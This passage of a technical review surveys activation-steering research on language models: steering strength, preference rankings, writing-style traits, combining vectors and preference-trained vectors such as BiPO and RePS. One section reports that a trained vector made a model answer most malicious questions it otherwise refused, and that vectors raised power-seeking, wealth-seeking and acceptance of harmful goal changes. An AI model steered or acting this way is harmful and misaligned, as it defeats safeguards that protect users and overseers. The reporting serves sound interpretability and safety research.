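Cho concludes that the models' representations encode graded sensitivity, which graded steering can recover. Pairs in higher grades did change more, but this supports the conclusion only weakly because those pairs received stronger pushes. As with opposite pushes on two tasks, the strengths of the pushes already contained much of the ranking. Cho also edited the representations after extracting them from the models, so the experiment measured distances between representations, not what the models would write or choose.

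### Strength of steering and choices about pain and pleasure

The preceding experiments used fairly strong steering, and weak steering may have no visible effect. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) measured how the effect changes with steering strength in Gemma-2-9B. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", and in others choosing 2 brought pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "excruciating".

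The steering vector was the average activation on pleasure prompts minus the average on pain prompts, scaled to length 1. Bianco and Shiller added ε times this vector at the last token, with ε between −200 and +200, and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3". This difference was 1.25 without steering, which corresponds to choosing 2 over 3 about 78% of the time.

| Layer steered | Change at ε = −200 | Change at ε = +200 |
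|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.50 | +0.13 |
| 13 | +0.56 | −0.69 |
| 14 | −1.03 | +1.19 |
| 15 | −1.56 | +0.94 |

At layer 15, the strongest steering moved the probability of choosing 2 over 3 to about 90% in one direction and 42% in the other. Between ε = −2 and ε = +2, the effect was close to zero. The effect reversed at layer 13 but had the expected sign at the layers on either side. A researcher who tested only one layer could get the sign of the effect wrong.

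As a check, Bianco and Shiller steered at layer 15 along the difference between the output vectors for "2" and "3". This changed the logit difference by about +50 and −59 at the same strengths. The pleasure–pain vector thus only weakly influenced a choice that other directions could easily control. It had a somewhat larger effect when they added it to the output of the attention heads in layer 14, changing the logit difference by at most +2.00 and −2.19.

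Even this modest effect is hard to interpret, because every pleasure prompt attaches the feeling to option 2 and every pain prompt attaches it to option 3. The vector may therefore encode the difference between the numbers as well as the difference between pleasure and pain. Swapping the numbers in half of the prompts would help separate the two differences.

The ten intensities of pain could also have tested ranking within a group. Probes could predict much of the intensity from the activations, although Bianco and Shiller tested them on the same prompts they were fitted to. But the steering vector came from only two averages, and the main steering results are averaged over all the prompts, so they don't show whether steering would widen or narrow the difference in how the model treats a pain of 3 and a pain of 7.

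### Steered answers and steered choices

A steered model that rates cheese tasks more highly may still not choose them more often. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of gap in willingness to take risks, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two gambling games and two personality questionnaires. In one game the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the other how many times to pump up a balloon. Each extra card or pump increases both the possible reward and the risk of losing it.

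The researchers extracted steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The first group used instructions about one of the games, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". The second used the model's own choices, comparing situations where it took more risk with situations where it took less. The third used descriptions of people who take risks, and the fourth used general personality profiles that never mention risk.

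They steered the same layers during the games and the questionnaires and compared each effect with the effects of random directions. The table gives the median effect in standard deviations of the random effects. An individual result counted as clear only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about a game | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 |
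| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

For instructions, the two questionnaire figures come from a general personality test and a test that asks directly about risky activities. Vectors from the two kinds of description had no clear effect on choices in any of 40 combinations of method, model and game, but they changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40. Making the vectors up to eight times stronger didn't make them affect choices.

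Instructions appeared to affect both, but their effect on choices depended mostly on cues about quantity. Telling a model to flip as many cards as possible encourages it to choose large numbers as well as to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions representing such cues from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on choices, and that effect was no longer clear at any steering strength. The vectors derived from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

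Those choice-based vectors affected a much narrower range of choices than you would expect from the word "risk". A vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. A vector built from choices between cheese tasks could be similarly narrow, and might affect choices about writing tasting notes but not about explaining rennet.

Combining vectors showed especially clearly that a model's answers and choices can be steered separately. When the researchers combined a vector that changes choices with one that changes answers, both moved in the intended direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the answer vector, answers and choices moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

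The forum version of the work on Gemma's preferences contains a similar result. Steering the tokens of a task shifted Gemma's choices but had no noticeable effect on how it rated the task. Steering the token that opens the model's turn changed the ratings in two of the three response formats. The effect of steering therefore depends on which tokens are steered as well as on the source of the vector. Asking a steered model which cheeses it prefers is a poor substitute for having it choose between them.

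### Choices and other behavior

Even without steering, a model's measured preferences predict some kinds of behavior better than others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how much five leading models preferred different entities and then asked them for donation advice. All five gave advice that matched their preferences without being told to act on those preferences.

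The link to task performance was much weaker. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the task involved an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and the other two showed no significant relationship. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether outcomes a model prefers can serve as rewards. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges preferred the work written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance.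 They preferred the work written when models were simply urged to do well 76.8% of the time, so they could detect differences in quality.

The preferences a model shows in one setting also may not guide its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences measured in dedicated tests with those inferred from strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the tests than in the games.

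These three studies limit what we could conclude from a successful choice experiment, although none of them used steering. If steering reversed Gemma's ranking of C1 and C3, it might also change which task Gemma recommends, but there would be little reason to expect Gemma to write a better list of cheeses or a worse tasting note.

### The order within a topic before and after steering

A limited search found no study that steers a model's activations towards a topic and measures how the model ranks options within that topic before and after steering.

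*SteerEval* (2026) contains a suitable measurement, although it steers a recommendation system by editing a written profile of the user to request more or less of a tag, such as a film genre. It records where the user's correct next item ranks among 50 items that share the tag or, when the correct item lacks the tag, among 50 unrelated items. The rank within each group changed little, so the edits mostly moved the group as a whole. A vector could behave differently, but the same measurement would work for cheese tasks.

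The closest experiment with activations reorders documents that answer the same search query. Wang, Chen and Verberne (2026), in *RankSteer*, start with a model that reads one document at a time and answers whether it is relevant. The logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" gives the document's score, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Their edit has the form

h ← h − α(h·v_dec)v_dec − β(h·v_evid)v_evid

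at the last token of every layer. The vector v_dec is the difference between the output vectors for "Yes" and "No". The vector v_evid comes from the average difference between relevant and irrelevant documents, after removing the part that lies along v_dec. A third, optional direction adjusts the first term according to the role described in the prompt.

This steering depends on the input, but if the score were just v_dec·h at the final layer, the edit would multiply every score by 1 − α, since v_evid is perpendicular to v_dec and the evidence term would have no effect. For α below 1, the documents would stay in the same order. Any reordering must therefore come from the role adjustment or from nonlinear processing, including the layers that follow the earlier edits.

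The edit improved the order on new queries from the same collection. The full method raised nDCG@10, a score that is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top, from 0.62 to 0.65 on Llama, 0.51 to 0.64 on Mistral and 0.62 to 0.66 on Qwen. In a separate test on Llama, random directions with the same coefficients produced no improvement. This is good evidence that steering can change a ranking among closely related options without anyone setting a strength for each one by hand.

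Wang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about whether steering can install a preference. The vectors came from documents that people had labelled relevant or irrelevant and that the model already ranked correctly. The researchers wanted to make better use of relevance information already in the activations, and their analysis suggests that the edit tightened an existing ranking. They didn't try to impose an arbitrary order, such as placing documents about fresh cheese above equally relevant ones about aged cheese.

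## Steered writing: which preferences a vector expresses, and how several combine

Many preferences concern how a text reads. Someone may want summaries with headers, or emails with short sentences and some sarcasm. These preferences are often narrower than liking a topic, and one person usually has several, so writing is a good test of how much detail steering vectors can encode, both alone and together.

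### Why some behaviors resist a single direction

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured effects on individual inputs. They used contrastive activation addition to make one vector for each of 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. They then steered chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that showed the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference against steering strength is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means the vector moves the model away from the behavior. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

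The answer labels explained some of the variation. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that A and B marked the behavior equally often, some vectors worked better when the answer matching the behavior was B and others when it was A. Results differed similarly between "Yes" and "No".

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict how well a vector will work. On 36 datasets of the same kind, steering moved about a third of Llama 2 7B's answers the wrong way, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. For each training question, they measured the cosine between its activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. They call this cosine directional agreement.

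An invented example in two dimensions shows why this might matter. Suppose three questions give the differences (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.87, 0), and their cosines with it are 1, 0.8 and 0.8. If the differences are instead (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.4, 0.2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the first two but −0.45 with the third. If the model's answer to each question depends on movement along that question's own difference, adding the average shifts the first two answers in the intended direction and the third in the opposite direction.

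Datasets with higher agreement did have larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. A measure of separation also predicted success. The researchers projected the activations onto the steering direction and calculated

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √( (s₊² + s₋²)/2 )

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behavior, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d′ of 4 and the two groups barely overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1 and a large overlap.

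These measures are more useful for predicting which behaviors will steer well than for improving the vectors. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors did not steer better overall. The extra agreement may have come from the shared instruction rather than from the behavior.

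The thesis also reports that other linear directions could fully separate the two groups on a dataset where steering worked poorly. But these directions were fitted and tested on the same 1,000 activations, and a linear boundary can separate almost any two groups among 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. The separation is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the behavior clearly in a direction that the average misses.

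### When the best direction changes with the question

Low agreement can have different causes. Robertson and colleagues separate two of them with a measure called granularity. With persona vectors, each question yields several activation differences, one for each pair of opposing instructions. Granularity is

G = γ / A

where A is the average cosine between all pairs of differences and γ is the average over pairs that share a question. A high value means that the instructions agree on a direction for each question, but that this direction rotates from one question to the next.

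Suppose a researcher wants a vector for liking aged cheese. The training set has one question about serving cheese and one about cooking with it, each asked under two pairs of instructions. The table gives the activation differences in two imaginary models.

| | Direction depends on the question | Direction depends on the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, instructions 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Serving, instructions 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
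| Cooking, instructions 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Cooking, instructions 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Average cosine with the steering vector | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| γ | 1 | 0 |
| Granularity | 3 | 0 |

The steering vector is (0.5, 0.5) and directional agreement is the same in both models. Better instructions might correct the vector in the right-hand column, but no instructions would help in the left-hand column, because serving and cooking need different directions and a fixed vector can only be a compromise between them.

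Robertson and colleagues measured granularity for 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, then searched for the best layer and steering strength for each concept. Granularity correlated at 0.44 with the number of trials the search needed to reach 95% of its best score, and at −0.46 with the best score itself. The paper's abstract calls these Pearson correlations, while its main text gives rank correlations of 0.37 and −0.46. Either way, the relationship is moderate, and a correlation of −0.46 leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

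The more specific concepts tended to have higher granularity, which suggests that detailed preferences are harder to steer. A professional tone scored about 93 out of 100 on all three models. Constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, which had higher granularity on each model, scored only 61, 82 and 66. This comparison favors the professional tone, though, because chat models usually sound professional without steering.

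In a further analysis, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. Reweighting the instructions to reduce the variation from these combinations changed the steering score by an average of only 0.1 points.

Granularity isn't a perfect measure of rotation between questions, because other factors also affect it. Ten of the 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B had values below 1, meaning that differences from the same question were less alike than differences overall. This can happen when the instructions have a strong effect, as in the right-hand column of the table, so a low value doesn't guarantee a stable direction.

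Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful vector often exists and that the main difficulty is how much work it takes to find a good layer and strength. Their search supports this for many concepts. But the score is the average of concept expression and coherence, so a perfectly coherent text with no trace of the concept would get 50. On Gemma 2 2B, the best scores for evil and self-deprecating text were 55 and 57, so any useful effect was small. The search took its directions from averages, so a low score doesn't prove that every direction would fail.

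### Thirty-six writing preferences

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) reports the broadest test of steered writing so far. It covers 36 preferences on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes emails or summaries for users with different preferences. For example, one user wants news summaries to have a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book.

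The vectors are persona vectors, made from answers to everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions and the opposing instructions. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept positive examples scoring above 50 and negative examples scoring below 50.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector separately. They tried layers 16 and 20 with whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, testing each setting on five questions, and then searched around the best strength in steps of 0.1. They chose the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, again as scored by GPT-4.1-mini.

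Even with this tuning, some vectors produced little of the trait or made the text incoherent. Incoherence was more common on Qwen and missing traits on Llama. The table lists the traits that ranked among the ten best or ten worst on both models.

| Among the ten best on both | Among the ten worst on both |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person narration |
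| Formal tone | Question-and-answer structure |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Capitals for emphasis | Screenplay style |

Other traits depended on the model. Emojis worked very well on Qwen but not on Llama, and onomatopoeia did the reverse.

Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering works best for traits that affect the structure or style of the whole text and match how the models usually write. They find it works worst for unconventional traits that appear only in certain places, such as rhyme, which matters most at the ends of lines. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Steering works well for rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis, though each affects only a few words, and badly for a screenplay format, which affects the whole text.

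Another possible explanation is that traits differ in how much they depend on the surrounding text. A rhetorical question can go almost anywhere, so adding a constant vector that makes such questions more likely may be enough. A rhyme must match an earlier line, and a question-and-answer structure requires the model to keep track of whose turn it is. The same vector at every token can't supply that information, although it might activate a process in the model that does. This explanation also has exceptions, since third-person narration seems to need little coordination with the surrounding text.

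The ranking uses the trait score after steering, so it favours traits that the models often show anyway, such as the bullet points and formal tone common in chatbot answers. The increase over unsteered text would better measure what the vector adds.

### From short questions to emails and summaries

A steering vector is more useful if it works on tasks unlike its training examples. Subbiah and colleagues applied their tuned vectors to 100 email and 125 summary tasks, each based on a source document. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. The researchers suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so a strong style may be unnatural in them. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly on both models, while tweet style became considerably stronger.

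These results probably overstate how much the change of task matters. The researchers had picked each vector's settings for high scores on a handful of the short questions, and scores selected this way tend to fall on new tests. They also switched from GPT-4.1-mini, which scored answers to the short questions from 0 to 100, to GPT-4o, which scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2. The change of judge could account for some of the gap and for the surprising rise in tweet style.

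Tan and colleagues tested a milder change, keeping the same questions but adding instructions for or against the behavior. Vectors that worked in the original setting tended to work in the new one, though on average less well. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because steering is often meant to produce behavior the model wouldn't otherwise show.

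### Adding several vectors

Several vectors that each express one simple preference might combine to express a detailed one. A researcher could add a vector for aged cheese to one for blue cheese, and their strengths would determine how the model ranks an aged Gouda against a young blue. This requires each vector to keep its intended effect when the other is present. Hewitt's pair of vectors is an extreme example of failure, because their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

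Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining vectors. Take two vectors v₁ and v₂ with separately tuned strengths α₁ and α₂. The simplest method adds each vector at its own layer, and if both have the same best layer, it moves the second to a neighbouring one. The other three combine the vectors at a single layer:

- Orthogonalised: h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂⊥, where v₂⊥ = v₂ − (v₂·v̂₁)v̂₁ and v̂₁ is v₁ scaled to length 1
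- Tuned mean: h ← h + (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2
- Unit norm: h ← h + α(v̂₁ + v̂₂)/2, with one shared strength α

Orthogonalising removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first. This prevents overlapping vectors from pushing too hard in their shared direction, but it can also weaken the second trait. If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), then v₂⊥ = (0, 0.8). With both strengths at 1, the total push is (1, 0.8). Its component is 1 along v₁ but only 0.04 along v₂, so the second trait gets almost no push. Reversing the order would leave the first trait with almost no push instead.

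The researchers tested pairs of traits on the original short questions, with the original judge, to separate the effect of combining vectors from that of changing tasks. The table shows the average drop in trait score compared with steering for one trait alone, and the coherence of the combined output.

| Method | Qwen: fall in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: fall in trait score | Llama: coherence |
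|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and only the unit-norm methods kept average coherence above the threshold of 75. One trait often dominated the other. For example, the unit-norm method at layer 20 on Qwen produced average scores of 63.0 and 49.7 for the two traits.

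If combining vectors weakens some preferences more than others, the ranking of options could change. Suppose a researcher wants blue cheese to count for twice as much as aged cheese, so a young blue gets a value of 2 and an aged Gouda gets 1. If the combined vectors produce only 25% of the intended effect for blue and 60% for aged, the values become 0.5 and 0.6, and the Gouda ranks above the blue.

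Geometry explains part of the trade-off with coherence. If n vectors are perpendicular and each has length a, their sum has length a√n, so four vectors at full strength shift the activations twice as far as one. The text may stay coherent only if the total shift does not exceed some limit. If one vector at full strength reaches that limit, two vectors can each have only 71% of full strength, and four only 50%. Vectors that point in partly similar directions have a longer sum, which leaves less strength for each.

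The unit-norm method avoids incoherence by applying each vector more weakly. Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, regardless of how many traits they combined. Each vector therefore contributes about one average length when two traits are combined, which is roughly the lowest strength in the first round of tuning, and half that when four are combined. Weak steering may explain some of the 40.1-point fall on Qwen, especially since coherence was high, at 97.0.

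The test with more vectors used the PLUME emails and summaries. GPT-4o rated how well the text met each preference, from −2 to 2. Scores fell for every method as the number of vectors grew. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below, so on average the text barely reflected the user's preferences or went against them. The unit-norm methods became more coherent as traits were added, which is consistent with their weaker total steering. Unit norm at layer 20 gave the best balance on Qwen, and the tuned mean did on Llama.

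A higher α might recover some of the lost traits, as Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge, but it would also bring back the risk of incoherence. This test changes the task as well as the number of vectors, so the low scores with four vectors aren't due only to combining them. The tests on pairs are better evidence that vectors interfere with each other.

### Steering for individual people

A person's preferences could also determine the mixture. Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Diaconescu first made a vector for the whole population from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

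In the main test, an automatic classifier scored toxicity, profanity and attacks on identity in the model's response to each of 100 prompts and in the response a person had preferred. The error was the average difference between the two responses' scores. It was 0.0215 without steering, and fell by 31% at a steering strength of 0.3 and by 24% at 0.6. Only the reduction at 0.6 was statistically significant (p = 0.007, compared with p = 0.094 at 0.3), because the effects at 0.3 varied more across prompts.

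Diaconescu argues that the vector captures people's values rather than just reducing toxicity, because nearly all the improvement came from sensitive or borderline prompts. But the error on harmless prompts was already only 0.005, so a vector that reduced toxicity everywhere could produce much the same pattern. One of the thesis's examples fits this simpler explanation: on a prompt about assisted suicide, the preferred response had a higher toxicity score than the unsteered one, but steering lowered the score.

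For individual users, Diaconescu made separate vectors for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, and combined them as

v_u = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

with different weights for each user u. One set of weights came from how toxic, profane and so on the user's disliked responses were. Another came from a statistical model fitted to 26,762 choices in the dataset, which could also assign negative weights.

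The test for individuals measured whether steering raised the probability of the user's preferred response more than that of the rejected one. It did so for 59.9% of 197 records with the weights based on dislikes, 55.3% with the fitted weights and 54.3% with the population vector. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the study doesn't establish that personal vectors work better than a shared one. The 59.9% is also the best result from several steering strengths. Giving each user someone else's vector would test more directly whether the weights matter.

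Another problem with combining vectors is that positive and negative weights can partly cancel. In the fitted weights, this left the personal vectors about 27 times shorter than the population vector on average. Suppose two vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and a user's weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The combination is (0, 0.1), which is short and points along the second axis, although both original vectors point mostly along the first. Scaling it up to length 1 would magnify that small remainder tenfold. When Diaconescu rescaled the personal vectors to a common length, the text broke down at a strength of 1.0.

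Even the population vector worked only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Perplexity, a measure that rises when text becomes unnatural, was 7.7 without steering and 41 at a strength of 1.5. At 2.0 it was 48,581, and the model was repeating itself.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let users influence how strongly a chatbot was steered. Fourteen people planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with Gemma 2 9B. Each task had one steering vector, such as one running from budget to luxury options. In one version of the chatbot, people set the steering strength with a slider. A second version set it in advance from their choices between sample responses, and a third adjusted it according to how satisfied their messages sounded. Participants also used an ordinary chatbot that they could influence only through their messages.

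Before the tasks, participants rated their own preferences on each scale. The researchers measured the preference expressed in each chatbot message by comparing the message with restaurant and business reviews at the two ends of the scale. Participants' ratings correlated with the preferences measured in the messages at 0.46 for the slider version and 0.59 for the version that asked in advance. The correlations for the other two versions were weaker and not statistically significant.

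The higher figure is hard to credit to steering. In the version that asked in advance, steering strength had almost no correlation with the preference expressed in the messages (0.04), compared with 0.54 in the slider version. One participant had a setting that strongly favoured budget gifts and then asked for diamond studs. Requests like this may have brought the messages closer to people's preferences despite the steering. The analysis also treats each message as a data point, but messages from the same person aren't independent, so 14 people provide less evidence than the number of messages suggests.

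The slider can express a degree of preference, such as mildly favouring cheaper restaurants. This is more detailed than a like or a dislike, and it could order restaurants by price. But it covers only one scale, and the user sets the position on it. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, Bo and colleagues steered along two scales at once, and both effects mostly persisted. They had picked the two scales with the lowest correlation, which may explain why this pair interfered less than the PLUME traits.

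### Larger models, better tuning and other judges

The weak results on PLUME come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond better. The scores from Robertson and colleagues give this idea limited support. Averaged over the 20 concepts, the best score was about 75 on Gemma 2 2B, 87 on Gemma 3 27B and 78 on Llama 3.3 70B. These models differ in more than size, but the largest was not the easiest to steer.

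A stronger objection is that the steering may not have been tuned well enough. Subbiah and colleagues tried only two layers, while Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer for Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 5 to 45 depending on the concept. A wider search might find settings that work for some of the traits that failed. Searching would be much harder for combinations, because four vectors have four strengths and four layers to set. Vectors trained on preference pairs might also work better than vectors computed as differences between average activations.

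Language models assign all the PLUME scores, and the choice of judge can change them a lot. When Robertson and colleagues gave the same responses to three judge models, the average concept scores were 59, 48 and 40. The judges' scores were mostly consistent about which settings steered more strongly, with correlations above 0.8. The drops in the two-vector test are therefore probably real, since one judge scored both the single and the combined traits, but their size could depend on that judge. A judge may also score "sharply critical" or "highly inquisitive" differently from the person who wanted that style.

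The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the problem could get worse in larger models. Its author used Claude to test Gemma 3 models of several sizes by asking what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the activation for "owl" minus the activation for "hawk" in a sentence about the bird, and the author looked for strengths that made the model answer "owl" without ruining its performance on five simple Python questions. The range of such strengths was narrower in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they answered "owl".

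Two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, showed a similar trend on the three smallest models. In the comments, readers objected that the post used the simplest form of steering and very few questions. One reported seeing no clear decline when testing a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that a specific false fact may be unusually hard to steer towards and suspected that larger models store facts more redundantly, making them harder for a single vector to override.

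A preference may lack that protection, because no stored fact contradicts it. Gilg and colleagues reliably steered Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks, but their method marked the favoured task for the model. A vector that steers writing has to produce the right style at every token without such a marker.

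## Benchmark comparisons: steering against training

Preference pairs can specify an order within a topic, but most comparisons between training and steering change the data, the objective (the quantity that training minimises) and the form of the edit at once. The most useful experiments hold at least one of these fixed.

### What a preference pair adds

DPO turns each pair into a loss. Let x be the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. If π is the model during training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, the loss for the pair is

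L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant β limits how far training moves the model, and a larger β allows less movement.

In the six-task example, the model picks C1 over C3 79% of the time. Suppose a researcher marks C3 as the preferred answer. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of C3 to 60% and lowers that of C1 to 40%, the bracket becomes log(0.60/0.21) − log(0.40/0.79), which is 1.73. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.61. If training had moved C3 to 10% and C1 to 90%, the loss would have risen to 0.74. The calculation doesn't include mathematics, so the pair affects only the order within the topic.

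A difference of means can use the same pairs. In the linear setting of derivation two, each option i has an output vector uᵢ, and adding v raises its score by uᵢ·v. Suppose the researcher wants the order C3, C2, C1 and averages the differences between the preferred and rejected options over all three pairs:

v = ⅓[ (u₃ − u₂) + (u₂ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₁) ] = ⅔(u₃ − u₁).

C2 wins one pair and loses one, so it cancels out of the vector. This can put C2 in the wrong place, for example when u₁ = (0, 0), u₂ = (3, 1) and u₃ = (1, 0), and the three tasks start out equally preferred.

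| Vector | Rise for C1 | Rise for C2 | Rise for C3 | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (0.67, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.67 | C2, C3, C1 |
| Another vector, (1, −2.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | C3, C2, C1 |

Minimising the DPO loss over v leads to a vector like the second one. At v = 0, every pair has the same weight, so the first step of gradient descent points along the difference of means. After that step, the pairs that v orders correctly lose weight, and the pair that it gets wrong (C3 over C2) gains it. The two methods agree when all the differences share a direction. Otherwise, averaging can lose distinctions that minimising the loss would keep.

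Both rows use the same data and the same form of edit, so only the objective explains the better order. But a better objective wouldn't help with the sandwich and the Greek salad, since those two prompts need different shifts.

### One vector, trained on pairs

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2024) trains a steering vector this way. Its method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), freezes the model's weights and minimises the DPO loss over v alone, with the unsteered model as π₀. At each step it randomly adds v or −v, and it swaps the preferred and rejected answers when it adds −v, so that subtracting the trained vector produces the opposite behaviour.

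Cao and colleagues developed BiPO in response to a problem with contrastive activation addition, which takes its activations at an answer letter supplied by the researcher. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a question about secretly keeping some buried gold, appended the letter for keeping it, and added the wealth-seeking vector. The model still recommended honesty in the text that followed, so its activations at the letter did not reliably predict what it would write next. BiPO instead works directly on the probabilities of whole written answers.

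GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the BiPO vector for power-seeking raised Llama's average score from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.20. Across four traits, BiPO shifted scores over a wider range than two kinds of untrained vector did. It also made the model answer 73% of a set of malicious questions, while the model answered none with either untrained vector.

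Adding the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors raised both traits further than either vector did alone, to 2.67 and 2.30. Subbiah and colleagues found the opposite for pairs of writing traits. Power and wealth are closely related, though, so the two vectors may partly have the same effect. Combining less related vectors, for hallucination and for accepting harmful changes to the model's goals, also raised both scores. These ratings covered only the traits, while the PLUME experiments also found a loss of coherence.

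*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* introduces a later method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), and compares several objectives on the same data. It tests them on AxBench, where a model must follow an ordinary instruction while including a concept such as "terms related to apple trees". The RePS experiments used 72 training pairs per concept. Each pair has two answers to the same instruction, and only the preferred answer contains the concept.

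RePS drops the frozen model from the loss. When the researcher adds the vector, the loss depends on

Δ = (b/|y_c|) log p(y_c|x) − (1/|y|) log p(y|x)

where y_c is the answer with the concept, y is the ordinary answer, |·| is an answer's length in tokens, and p is the steered model. The factor b gives y_c more weight when the unsteered model finds it unlikely. A second term trains the same direction for suppression: it removes whatever part of the activation points along the vector and then favours the ordinary answer. The paper argues that BiPO's comparison with the original model holds back unusual behavior, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

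A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0. The researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others. The table gives the average scores for Gemma models, with the layer that each set of concepts came from.

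| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Vector, imitating y_c | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 | – | – |
| Vector, difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | – | – |
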